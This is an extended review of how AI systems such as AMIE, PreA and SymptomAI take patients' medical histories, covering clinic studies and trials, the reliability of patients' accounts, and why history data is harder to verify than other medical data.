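A relative may notice what the patient can't, such as repeated questions or a change in personality. In *Unintended medication discrepancies and associated factors upon patient admission*, family members helped establish the medication list for 43.7% of patients. The man with undiagnosed acromegaly saw a doctor only because his son insisted, so the son might have been worth questioning too. But someone who sees a patient every day may miss a slow change for the same reason the patient does.

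*Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (Breithaupt, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes a voice system that interviewed 30 adults with suspected dementia, together with any relatives who had come along, on about 30 topics. The symptoms the system identified agreed reasonably well with those from specialists' interviews. The study did not compare interviews with and without relatives, so it can't show how much the relatives added.

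The system accepted an answer from either person. This suits a patient who can't remember, but it can hide a disagreement. A relative who has just heard the patient's answer may also go along with it, so the second report is no longer independent. Separate interviews would help, and they also matter for safety, because a patient may be unable to mention violence in front of the person responsible. However, the team considered them impractical for most clinic visits.

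### Measurements from home

Wearable devices don't rely on memory, so they could help date an illness. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) had 13,917 Fitbit users describe their symptoms to a chatbot and compared its diagnoses with data from the users' devices. Among 1,546 people whom the chatbot diagnosed with a respiratory infection, night-time heart rate and other signals shifted in the days before they reported symptoms. Time spent awake at night peaked around the day of the conversation.

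These are group averages, and a shift may be too small to see in one person. The chatbot's diagnoses also came from patients' accounts, so some labels were probably wrong. Nearly 400 conditions were tested, and most of the significant links were with respiratory and circulatory illnesses. A wristband can't measure whether BW's dizziness felt like spinning or faintness. A home blood pressure reading is useful too, but if the patient reports it from memory, it can be as wrong as any other answer.

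Wearables also create a privacy problem. Breda and colleagues are releasing the de-identified conversations to qualified researchers but withholding the raw sensor data, because they could not fully anonymise some of it.

### Giving the model the record

The version of AMIE that Brodeur and colleagues tested in a Boston clinic had no access to patients' records. With access, a model could ask "Are you still taking sertraline?" instead of "What medicines do you take?" Patients find it easier to recognise a medicine than to recall one, as the Scottish and Finnish figures suggested. But the question is also leading, and a patient may agree out of politeness. The model would then treat the drug as confirmed by two sources when it has only the old record.

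A medical AI needs a rule for handling conflicts between the patient's account and the record. Many AI systems that remember past conversations replace an old fact with the user's latest statement, so a patient's casual "I don't take anything" could erase a prescription. In *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents*, Pugh, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept the patient's statements separate from the clinical record. A model then classified each new statement as agreeing with the record, contradicting it, adding something missing or being irrelevant. They instructed the model to trust old medication lists less but to keep trusting old allergy records.

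The team tested this on 675 health-coaching sessions for 26 patients, which combined real text messages with invented medical conflicts. The model found 84.4% of the invented conflicts. When it worked from facts another model had extracted from the conversations, lost details reduced its performance by a further 13.6%. A model wrote the conflicts and their labels, and no clinicians checked them, so real conflicts may be harder to spot.

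Models also make mistakes when reading the record. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) tested models on reconciling medication lists and found that they missed medicines more often than they added wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and data format. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes errors that came from the record itself. One patient appeared to be on two similar blood pressure drugs, but a free-text comment explained that one was a temporary substitute during a shortage. Another had type 1 diabetes but no insulin on record, because a hospital supplied it.

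Reading the clinical notes as well as the medication list can help, because notes often mention that a patient has started or stopped a drug. But the notes and the list may use different names for the same medicine. *Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (2026) warns that this can make them appear to disagree when they don't.

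Copying creates the opposite problem, false agreement. If one doctor records a symptom and four others paste the sentence into later notes, a model may count five sources. In the worked example, the chance of disease would still be 29%, however many copies the model found. To avoid counting copies as separate sources, a system needs a record of where each statement came from, which most notes don't include.

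### Letting AI take the history and a doctor decide

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version of AMIE that takes the patient's history but is not allowed to give them a diagnosis or treatment advice. A second model checks each reply and rewrites any that contain advice. The system then drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. A doctor reads these alongside the full transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The doctor remains responsible for the decision but doesn't have to be present for the interview.

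Patient actors presented each of 60 scenarios to AMIE, to an early-career primary care doctor, and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All three used text chat and were not allowed to give advice. More experienced doctors reviewed the results without knowing who had done each interview.

| | AMIE | Primary care doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
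| Right diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Reviewer approved the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80% | 93.3% |
| Invented or misremembered content | 12.5% | 21% | 14.3% |
| Favourable rating for overall quality after review | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

AMIE also covered more of the warning signs listed for each case (64.2%, against 40.0% and 51.7% for the two groups of clinicians). The clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working, and doctors are used to discussing diagnoses as they go. Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates the clinicians' performance.

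Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full consultation by text took in an earlier study. But the reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in only 6.7% of scenarios and made them worse in 21.7%. The edits were more useful for correcting facts. In one case, AMIE's note left out the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen, then used the absence of that pain to argue against gallbladder inflammation. A reviewer can catch that by comparing the note with the transcript.

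If the patient gave the wrong answer, the transcript and the note will agree, and a reviewer may have no reason to doubt them. The study didn't test this, because the actors worked from scripts. Some reviewers wanted an easier way to contact the patient directly, which would have let them ask again.

An early summary can also influence what the doctor asks next. Doctors in the Boston study said that AMIE's summaries let them spend visits verifying information rather than gathering it, but the physicians supervising the chats warned that clinicians might anchor on its diagnoses, sticking with them despite later evidence. A doctor who reads "sudden onset" may ask the patient to confirm it, and a patient who has already said this to the chatbot will probably say "yes". If the doctor asked the patient to describe the problem before opening the summary, the second account would be somewhat more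 independent, though this would use up some of the time saved.

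## Results with real patients

The Boston study was AMIE's first test with real patients, whose histories nobody had written in advance. A scan or a specialist's opinion can later show whether a diagnosis was right, but to check the patient's account, researchers need a second source for each fact, such as a pharmacy record or an old hospital letter. Researchers who test these systems on patients have mostly checked the diagnosis instead, or measured something easier, such as how long the doctor took.

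### The AMIE clinic study

Brodeur and colleagues ran the study from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice with about 40,000 patients, part of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They invited people who had booked an urgent visit, meaning a prompt appointment for a single new problem that clinic staff had judged not to be an emergency. Each patient chatted with AMIE by text on a computer up to five days before the visit. A physician watched the whole chat by screen sharing and could stop it for any of four reasons, including a risk of harm or the patient's request. The same physician then talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes. At the visit, the patient saw a different doctor, who had received the transcript and a summary that included AMIE's possible diagnoses.

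The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent visits during the study, and 140 patients agreed by phone to take part. Of those, 114 started a chat and 100 finished it. Among the 14 who didn't finish, seven had technical trouble or departed from the protocol, five had a system failure, and two had problems the study excluded. Two of the 100 then missed their appointments, one because the symptoms had cleared and the other because she was outside Massachusetts on the day of her video visit. That left 98 patients to analyse.

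Eight weeks after each visit, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's output read the patient's record and agreed on a final diagnosis. Two of them then looked for it on AMIE's list and accepted a very close match as correct. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts.

| Position of the final diagnosis on AMIE's list | Patients out of 98 | Share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
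| First | 55 | 56% | 46–66% |
| Top three | 73 | 75% | 66–83% |
| Top seven | 88 | 90% | 84–96% |

Doctors had similar results in the 1988 study of 119 primary care visits, where the clinician's hypotheses included the right diagnosis by the end of the history in 94% of cases. The comparison is rough, because AMIE could list seven diagnoses and the clinicians may have been considering fewer.

Only 46 of the 98 final diagnoses were supported by a test. The other 52 rested on the judgement of a clinician who had usually received AMIE's list beforehand, and many were for illnesses that cleared up without treatment. A doctor who reads "viral sinusitis" in the summary may well write it in the record, and eight weeks later the reviewers, who did not know what AMIE had suggested, would count AMIE as right. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in the 52 cases without a test, but the difference was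 not significant, and it could reflect either this influence or easier cases. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) reports that accuracy also remained high in the 46 tested cases, so the doctors' exposure to the list probably explains only a small part of the result.

### Whether the patients' accounts were right

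A panel of doctors rated the transcripts, but the study did not compare the histories with any outside source. The doctors judged the questions about past illness inadequate in two of the 98 chats, those about family illness in four, and those about medicines in one. In 43 chats, they thought it acceptable that AMIE had not covered family illness.

These ratings show whether AMIE asked sensible questions, but not whether the answers were true. If Boston patients forgot to mention their antidepressants as often as the women in the Finnish survey did, 45% of those taking one would have left it out, and the raters would have had no reason to object.

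The doctors who saw the patients could notice errors more easily, because they could open the medical record, examine the patient and check what AMIE had recorded. Counting their corrections would have been an easy way to measure how often the typed accounts were wrong. But the survey after each visit covered helpfulness, harm, trust and whether the doctor had behaved differently, so the study has no such count.

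The clinic's booking records gave the wrong reason for two patients' visits. During the chat, one patient turned out to want to discuss something related to pregnancy and the other something related to mental health. The study excluded both topics, so the team removed both patients.

Two out of 114 is under 2%, but this counts only mismatches that broke a rule. A patient who booked about a cough but really wanted to talk about a painful knee would have stayed in the study, and nobody would have recorded the difference. Mismatches could also have kept people out, since someone whose booking mentioned anxiety but whose real complaint was a racing heart would not have qualified. Both cases also support interviewing patients, because a model that had only the booking record would have started from the wrong presenting complaint.

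Brodeur and colleagues also used a model to trace AMIE's list of diagnoses after every turn of the conversation. AMIE's uncertainty fell by a similar amount whether or not its final list was right, and its confidence did not predict its accuracy. Chats with a correct final list had much better lists from the first turn, and in the other chats the lists did not improve with more questions. A model that treats every answer as true would behave this way, because each answer narrows the list even when the answer is wrong. But an accurate history can also point to the wrong disease, and this analysis can't separate the two causes.

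### Who could take part

The study accepted only adults who were already patients of the practice, had English recorded as their main language, used its online portal, and had a laptop or desktop computer. A phone was not enough because the supervising physician had to see the patient's screen. The team excluded pregnant patients because of the ethics board's rules, and mental health complaints because nobody had tested AMIE on them, even in simulations.

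Participants were also younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients. People over 60 made more than half of urgent visits in those months, but only 39% of participants said they were 50 or older. BW, who was 66 when she went to her clinic with dizziness, belonged to the group that the study recruited least well. Supervisors noticed that older patients often needed long chats because they typed slowly and had long medication lists and complicated histories. Older patients who take ten or more medicines also report them less consistently than others, so the study had relatively few of the patients most likely to give AMIE wrong answers.

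The participants were probably comfortable with the task. Just over half said they were extremely confident filling in medical forms on their own, and 37% used a chatbot several times a week. The team first paid patients $25 for the chat, then raised the payment to $50 because recruitment was slow.

The supervision may also have changed what people typed. In Gale Lucas's experiment, people disclosed more when they believed that no human was controlling the interviewer. The Boston patients knew that a physician was watching and that their own clinic would read the transcript. Fewer than half felt that the system would keep their information confidential, or that it seemed honest and trustworthy. Actors in AMIE's earlier tests had given higher ratings for trust, which is not surprising, since they were not disclosing private information of their own.

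Other research suggests that a chatbot might sometimes encourage patients to be frank. Brodeur and colleagues cite interviews with patients who had used a chatbot built into a health system's records. Some trusted it more because it was convenient and did not judge them, particularly people from groups that have historically distrusted the health care system. The Boston study did not measure disclosure, so it doesn't show which effect was stronger.

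### How often the supervisors stepped in

No supervisor stopped any of the 100 chats, which is reassuring, but the sample is too small to rule out an uncommon danger. Even if 3% of chats with patients like these needed stopping, about one in 20 samples of this size would include none. The clinic's staff had also sent emergencies elsewhere before patients chatted with AMIE, so the study doesn't show whether AMIE would recognise a patient who needed an ambulance.

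The number of smaller interventions differs between versions of the study. The first version, a preprint, describes three. In one, the supervisor asked about symptoms and ruled out an emergency. In another, the supervisor explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the supervisor corrected AMIE after it told a patient that a past operation was still to come.

Reports of the version in *The Lancet* give higher numbers. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* describes one chat with a hallucination (something the model made up) and five in which clinical information was added. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) puts the total at "as many as six", presumably because one chat could belong to both groups. The hallucination is probably the misdated operation, so both versions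 seem to report the same single outright error by AMIE. The earlier version reports two additions and the later one five, perhaps because the journal version counts minor remarks that the first left out. Supervisors stepped in to add or correct something in between 3% and 6% of chats, and the higher figure is safer to quote.

The earlier version and the press reports give matching figures of 98 patients, 75% for the top three diagnoses and 56% or "more than half" for the first. In the 44 visits where doctors had read the transcript or summary, they found it helpful in 33 and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57%. In another 16 visits, the doctor had not had a chance to read it. One doctor rated a chat "somewhat harmful" because, according to Hits Radio, AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility and the patient became anxious.

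That case raises a problem that checking the history would not catch. AMIE gave patients its list of possible diagnoses up to five days before the doctor asked them anything. Someone who has read that migraine is possible may start to notice that bright light is unpleasant, and then report it as a symptom. Doctors said patients who had used AMIE arrived with well-formed stories. Some of that clarity is useful, since patients had organised their thoughts, but some could have come from AMIE's list. The team did not compare what patients told AMIE with what they later told the doctor.

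### How AMIE compared with the doctors

A panel of eight doctors also compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the clinicians who saw the patients. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses, or in how safe and appropriate the plans were. The clinicians' plans were more practical and more cost-effective.

The clinicians could examine patients, read their records and, in many cases, read AMIE's chat, while AMIE had only the typed conversation. It is therefore impressive that AMIE matched their score for diagnosis, but the diagnoses of clinicians who had read AMIE's list were not independent of it. Before the comparison, the team shortened the longer list in each pair to the length of the shorter one. The longer list was usually AMIE's, so this removed some of its extra chances to be right.

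The raters were not supposed to know which answers were AMIE's, but they could often tell. They made a guess in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right (59% of all cases), when chance alone would give 50%. The team also switched AMIE to a smaller, faster Google model after 50 chats because it was replying too slowly, so the results average two versions of the system.

Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026), Google's announcement of the journal version, has a headline that the study's design barely supports. All the patients used AMIE, so the study can't show what their visits would have been like without it. In a more careful account from March, Google explained that without a controlled comparison the study can't support numerical claims about AMIE's benefits. Patients' attitudes to AI improved after the chat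 and stayed improved after the doctor's visit, but this doesn't show that they got on better with their doctors.

Live supervision also used more of doctors' time than AMIE could plausibly have saved, because a physician had to supervise every chat from start to finish. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, pointed out in remarks quoted by Hits Radio that the study can't show how safe AMIE would be without that supervision. The researchers stress that their evidence does not yet support letting AMIE diagnose patients or decide their care by itself.

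### The PreA trial in China

Tao and colleagues had the comparison group that the Boston study lacked. They tested PreA, without the fine-tuning on real consultations that had made it worse, at two large teaching hospitals in western China between February and April 2025. The trial involved 111 specialists in 24 fields. The team randomly assigned 2,138 patients, or relatives answering for them, to one of three groups and analysed 2,069:

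- 691 used PreA by themselves on a phone
- 689 used PreA with help from a medical assistant
- 689 did not use PreA

Patients spent about three and a half minutes with PreA and took around nine turns, by voice or text. The specialist read PreA's report on the patient's phone just before the consultation. In the group without PreA, the report gave only the patient's age and sex.

| | PreA alone | No PreA |
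|---|---|---|
| Length of the consultation | 3.14 minutes | 4.41 minutes |
| Patients' rating of how easy it was to communicate (1 to 5) | 3.99 | 3.44 |
| Specialists' rating of how much the report helped (1 to 5) | 3.69 | 1.73 |

Consultations were 28.7% shorter with PreA. Patients who had an assistant's help averaged 3.17 minutes, no shorter than those who used PreA alone, so most people seem to have managed by themselves. The reduction appeared at every level of education and income.

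The doctors spent about 15 seconds reading each PreA report and about 4 seconds on the nearly empty ones. Including reading time, each patient took 3.39 minutes of the doctor's time with PreA and 4.48 without it, a 24% reduction. The patient's total time went up, because three and a half minutes with a chatbot replaced a little over one minute with a doctor. Many patients may have been happy with this, since they were waiting anyway.

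The length of a consultation is an objective measure, and random assignment makes it likely that PreA caused the difference. The ratings are weaker evidence because patients knew whether they had used PreA, and specialists compared a full report with one that listed two facts. Almost any report would have scored higher than the two-fact one.

For the same reason, the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from having an AI system ask the questions. Patients might have saved the doctor just as much time by filling in a good questionnaire in the waiting room. Brodeur and colleagues mention the Cornell Medical Index, a 1949 questionnaire that picked up diagnostically important information doctors had missed in their own interviews. A review from October 2026, *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, adds that PreA's reports contained suggested diagnoses and tests as well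 as the history. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions as one of its most valuable features, and 56 named its history-taking. Doctors may therefore have finished sooner partly because the report had already suggested what to do.

A shorter consultation can mean that the doctor skipped questions the patient had already answered, or questions that still needed asking. Tao and colleagues did not follow patients to see which diagnoses were right. They found that specialists who took part in the trial saw 28.5 patients per shift, compared with 24.8 for similar colleagues who did not. The team did not randomly assign doctors to the trial, so more efficient doctors may have been more willing to join.

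### What agreement with the doctors' notes proves

The trial came closer than the Boston study to checking the histories. The team took a random sample of 576 patients who had used PreA and compared its reports with the specialists' notes from the same visits. The reports and notes matched on the history in 65.8% of cases, on the diagnosis in 66.7% and on the tests to order in 70.7%. They conflicted in 2.8% to 5.7% of cases. In the rest, the specialist had written nothing the team could compare.

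Roughly three in ten patients had no history in their notes. Among the rest, PreA and the specialists agreed on at least 92% of the histories. But the patients without a recorded history may have differed from the others. A doctor in a hurry might leave out a routine history and write down an unusual one, or might have no time to record a complicated one.

A high rate of agreement is also weak evidence that the history was true, because the specialist had read PreA's report before meeting the patient and then heard the account from the same person. If a fifth of patients gave both PreA and the specialist the same wrong date for the start of their illness, the report and the note would agree perfectly, and both would be wrong for those patients. The comparison can reveal mistakes PreA made in recording what patients told it, as long as the specialist asked again and wrote down the answer.

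Tao and colleagues checked whether the specialists had simply adopted PreA's conclusions. They showed the report on the patient's phone to stop doctors from pasting its text into their notes. They also trained software to distinguish notes on patients who had used PreA from notes on those who had not, and it did no better than chance. This is good evidence that doctors did not copy the reports wholesale, but it doesn't rule out smaller influences, since a note that repeats one wrong date from a report reads like any other note.

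Blinded experts gave PreA's histories 4.73 out of 5 and the specialists' histories 2.93. The gap is less impressive than it looks because the comparison included the specialists' blank notes and left out cases in which the report and the note disagreed. If the experts gave every blank note the lowest mark of 1, the other notes would have averaged about 3.8. The experts judged whether each history was complete, appropriate and relevant, so a thorough but false history could also have scored well.

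The trial's patients were more varied than those in Boston. Their average age was 47.6, 37% had a monthly income below 2,000 yuan, and 15% had no more than primary schooling. In 22% of cases, a relative or other carer took part instead of the patient. The trial did not compare histories from carers with those from patients, although the notes might have shown whether one kind needed more correction. It excluded people with psychological disorders, so neither the trial nor the clinic study provides much evidence about patients whose illness affects how they describe it.

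### Other systems in clinics

Zeltzer and colleagues studied an AI system that interviews patients before a virtual urgent care visit. They reviewed completed visits and compared the system's first recommendations with the doctors' final ones. According to Brodeur and colleagues, the system combined several machine-learning models with fixed rules, and its diagnoses and plans were good enough to be potentially useful at intake. Licensed clinicians read the transcripts, and patients got prescriptions only after a physician's review.

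This design tests whether the software and a doctor recommend similar things for the same patient. It is a weaker test of whether the patient's account is accurate and complete, because the doctor starts from the transcript of the software's interview. If a patient forgets to mention an allergy and the doctor does not ask again, both could recommend the same unsuitable drug. In video or chat visits, the doctor also has less to check the account against, because a physical examination is limited or impossible.

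Two smaller studies measured how complete the recorded history was. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint*, a study without random assignment, found that histories recorded with a system called Spine-GPT covered more of 18 items than histories recorded without it. *Performance of artificial intelligence in the collection of patient history*, the French study in which general practitioners found the extra items tedious, used a better-controlled design. Each doctor interviewed a new patient as usual while transcription software ran in the background, which produced two histories of one conversation. The questions and answers were the same, so any difference between the histories must come from the recording. Because both histories rely on the same answers, comparing them can't reveal a patient's mistake. The study also excluded patients with cognitive impairments, who are among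 the most likely to make mistakes.

Most of these systems have a human check, but some checks could reveal more than others. The table draws on Brodeur and colleagues' descriptions.

| System | What it does | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE in Boston | Takes the history and lists possible diagnoses | A physician watches live and talks to the patient afterwards |
| Virtual urgent care (Zeltzer and colleagues) | Takes the history and recommends a diagnosis and treatment | A clinician reads the transcript and decides on prescriptions |
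| Mo, from the French company Alan | Answers patients' health questions | A physician rates each reply within 15 minutes |
| Therabot | Mental health support | Staff monitor every reply and contact the patient if one is unsafe |
| Hippocratic AI's agents | Low-risk tasks that involve no diagnosis | The agent hands over to a nurse |

A physician who rates Mo's replies can recognize bad advice for the symptoms a patient typed, but can't tell that the patient left one out unless the gap is obvious. The Boston supervisors had a better chance of finding an omitted symptom because they could talk to the patient directly. In one chat, a supervisor asked about symptoms that AMIE had left unresolved.

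Hospitals are already expanding such systems without waiting for trials of the histories they take. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reports that in December 2026 the institute was extending an AI voice agent to all eight of its North Carolina locations. In a pilot, the share of calls that went directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds, which is a measure of nurses' workload. For callers to a cancer centre, one missing detail can be dangerous. Someone on chemotherapy who mentions tiredness but forgets to mention a fever may have a serious infection, and counting calls would not show whether the agent had asked about fever.

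### People who consult a chatbot by themselves

People who describe their symptoms to a chatbot at home usually do so unsupervised, and often no doctor reads the conversation afterwards. They also decide for themselves what to do with the answer. Brodeur and colleagues cite research suggesting that chatbots with no link to the health system may underestimate how urgent a problem is, and that patients can't always tell whether the advice is adequate.

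Cotte and colleagues studied the care people planned to seek, and the care they got, after using an AI symptom checker. Xi (2026), writing for the website 2 Minute Medicine, summarises the results as less uncertainty among patients and more appropriate use of health care. Comparing people's plans before and after they use the software doesn't show how much of the change the software caused, because some people may change their minds simply from thinking their symptoms through as they answer questions. Less uncertainty is also a poor sign of accuracy. AMIE's uncertainty fell just as much in chats that ended with the wrong diagnosis, and a patient's may also fall after reading a confident but wrong answer.

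Tao and colleagues describe a randomised trial that comes nearer to what is needed, *A community co-designed LLM-powered chatbot for primary care* (2025). Its chatbot was for people in poorly served communities to use at home, so its designers focused on accessibility and on helping users understand AI. Tao and colleagues say that its intended users helped design it, as with PreA, and that the trial demonstrated its efficacy. They also warn that PreA itself may not work at home, where patients may have a poor internet connection, little understanding of AI, and no way to send their information to a hospital.

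Of the studies with members of the public, SymptomAI, which studied Fitbit users, has the most independent evidence about what patients reported, because the device data did not depend on anyone's memory. But those data could support only the timing of an illness. The study still relied on users' own accounts for details such as whether they had really had a sore throat since Tuesday or had forgotten a tablet.

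## Whether history-taking is harder than medicine's other data problems

Nobody can go back and check whether a Fitbit user's throat was sore last Tuesday, but a radiologist can look again at last Tuesday's X-ray. That difference is the main argument for calling history-taking the hardest data problem in medical AI. To see how well it holds up, we can ask four questions about the history and about five rival problems:

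1. If a fact is missing, can someone recover it later?
2. Is there an answer key, meaning an independent way to check the data?
3. Does the fact stay the same when someone collects it?
4. Can developers gather the data at scale?

Each "no" makes a problem harder. The questions are crude, because they ignore cost and privacy, and they may not all matter equally.

### How the history does on the four tests

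The history does badly on the first three. If a doctor didn't ask about palpitations in March, asking in June gets what the patient remembers by then. Pharmacy records can recover some forgotten medicines and show whether a patient's list is right, but most symptoms have no equivalent record. Researchers can use the final diagnosis as an answer key instead, but in the Boston study of AMIE, 52 of the 98 final diagnoses had no confirming test.

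Loftus's experiments suggest that collecting a history can change it. Brodeur and colleagues suspect that being watched by a physician made their patients less likely to confront AMIE with things they had read online.

Medical image datasets can be much larger than collections of history-taking conversations. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) describes a public collection of 377,110 chest X-rays from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, the Boston hospital whose clinic tested AMIE. The clinic completed 100 AMIE chats in about eight months. The hospital was taking the X-rays anyway, whereas Brodeur and colleagues had to recruit each patient, provide a physician to watch, and remove identifying details from every transcript by hand.

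### Five rival problems

Uncertain reference diagnoses affect almost every diagnostic model. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, used 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had each read. They treated the majority's reading as correct and scored three other radiologists against it. These three matched the majority about 95% of the time when the five had agreed, and 63% when the five had split three to two.

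Simple probability predicts this. If three in five radiologists choose one reading, another radiologist has about a 60% chance of choosing it too, and about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80 or more on 100 such images. A coin toss would score about 50, so scores on these images barely distinguish an expert from someone guessing.

Uncertain labels can also make a tool look more useful than it is. In Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély's *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 Hungarian high school students judged 50 knee X-rays for arthritis, with and without an AI assistant. According to the labels in the public collection the X-rays came from, the assistant raised the students' accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A radiologist and two trainees then regraded the X-rays and found 23 indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which could be chance. The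 three graders often disagreed, so their grades are better seen as a second opinion than as the truth.

Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, argues that such labels reflect a professional convention. Doctors diagnose myeloma, a blood cancer, partly by whether plasma cells make up at least 10% of the bone marrow, and specialists differ over which borderline cells to count. But the slide still exists, so another panel can recount the cells later. With a recorded interview, other doctors can reassess what the patient said, but they can't examine what the patient felt.

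Patients' records are often scattered across hospitals. Yang, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program*, compared hospital records with insurance claims for 246,128 volunteers in an American research programme. Of the diagnoses, procedures and drugs in the two sources, 59.4% fell in months when only one source had any entry for that patient. Some difference is inevitable because claims leave out unbilled care.

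Most of this information still exists somewhere, though. An earlier attempt to link the two sources matched 41% of participants, and Yang and colleagues matched 95% of those eligible. The technical barriers are also falling. Patel, Richwine and colleagues (2026) report in *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* that the share of American hospitals exchanging records more than tripled in a decade. But only 13% of family physicians said that outside medication data often arrived automatically and was easy to find and reconcile. Clinicians also don't always use the information available to them. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital interoperability by the numbers*, 71% of hospitals routinely had outside information available, while the figure for its use by clinicians was 42%.

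Data on rare diseases is scarce by definition. In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 1,000 hospital patients and confirmed a rare disease in 145. They gave five open models a list of each patient's symptoms and findings, about 128 on average, and asked for the ten most likely rare diseases. The best model included the right answer for 40% of the 192 diseases. The researchers attribute the errors mostly to the models' ranking, because nearly every patient's list contained at least one feature typical of the disease. But the patients whom the models diagnosed correctly had many more typical features, so ranking may explain fewer of the errors than the researchers suggest.

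Developers can make up for some of the scarcity with synthetic cases. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, trained a model called RaDaR on 49,170 published cases and 104,666 synthetic ones. They then randomly assigned 84 doctors to diagnose cases using internet search, either alone or with RaDaR, and accuracy was 21 percentage points higher with RaDaR. Developers can often get a confirmed diagnosis to check a model against eventually, but it comes slowly. According to *Rare diseases in Brazil*, the average time to diagnosis was 4.7 years in large surveys of European patients.

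Medical images are plentiful, but they differ from one scanner to another. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (Pritha, Wang and Hu, 2026) tested models on 460 liver scans from three machines. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a patient with cirrhosis higher than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. On one scanner, a model's AUC was 0.726 when its training data included scans from that machine and 0.171 when they did not.

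A score far below 0.5 suggested that something was wrong with the data. Pritha and colleagues found that their software had cropped the liver out of 115 scans, and they could rebuild the data because they still had the originals. The figure therefore overstates the effect of scanners alone. All six models in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 review, did slightly worse on outside data, which is more typical.

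Among medicine's other data, physical examination findings come closest to the history in difficulty. A tender abdomen may not be tender by evening, an anxious patient's blood pressure may rise because a doctor is measuring it, and someone has to be in the room to examine the patient. Datasets usually contain only a doctor's sentence about the finding, which can be as ambiguous as "no palpitations" in a history.

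Few studies have directly measured how much this limits AI. *We Need More Realistic Benchmarks for AI Models in Medicine* describes a test on real hospital records of patients with one of four abdominal diseases, such as appendicitis. The best model of the Llama 2 generation, now long out of date, correctly diagnosed 73% of cases when given all the information at once. When models had to request examination findings, blood results and scan reports, the best accuracy was 54.9%. Doctors averaged 89%. Because the models had to request all three kinds of information, the examination accounts for only part of their drop in accuracy.

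| Problem | Recoverable later? | Answer key? | Unchanged by collection? | Available at scale? | Measured example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's history | Medicines partly, symptoms rarely | Rarely | No | Partly | 100 AMIE chats in eight months |
| Uncertain reference diagnoses | Yes, if the image or sample survives | No | Yes | Partly, because experts' time is scarce | Radiologists match the majority 95% of the time on clear X-rays, 63% on disputed ones |
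| Records across hospitals | Mostly | Often | Yes | Yes | 59.4% of activity in months that only one source covers |
| Rare diseases | Partly | Often, after years | Yes | No | Best open model lists 40% of diseases in its top ten |
| Images from different sites | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | AUC of 0.726 with the scanner in training, 0.171 without (partly a data error) |
| Physical examination | Only if the sign persists | Sometimes, from a scan | Not always | No | 73% with all the facts, 54.9% when requesting them (includes tests) |

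These entries are judgements, and a reader could reasonably disagree with several. They rank the history and the physical examination as the hardest data to collect. The history is probably a little harder, because a second doctor can often repeat an examination an hour later and a scan may confirm the finding. The problems also overlap. If a study of history-taking uses final diagnoses as its answer key, any uncertainty in those diagnoses affects its results, and better access to records would fill in some of the medicines that patients forget.

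### The case against the claim

A sceptic can argue that histories are hard to collect only because busy clinicians have had to do it. Models that interview patients can gather their own data and record every question they ask. In the PreA trial, nearly 1,400 patients talked to the chatbot in about three months, and SymptomAI interviewed 13,917 people.

This is a good answer on scale and a partial one on recovery, but it doesn't provide an answer key. A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct a mistake that many patients share. If people often leave out their antidepressants, as they did in the Finnish survey, they will leave them out of a million transcripts too. Developers could check a sample against pharmacy records and adjust for the error rate, but that would work only for facts that leave a record.

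Chatbots can also give patients more time than clinics can. Many patients hold back because they don't want to take up the doctor's time, and some of the 20 Boston patients interviewed after using AMIE said it put less pressure on them than a clinic visit. Their doctors compared AMIE's summaries to the work of a third-year medical student and often found them more detailed than the usual intake notes.

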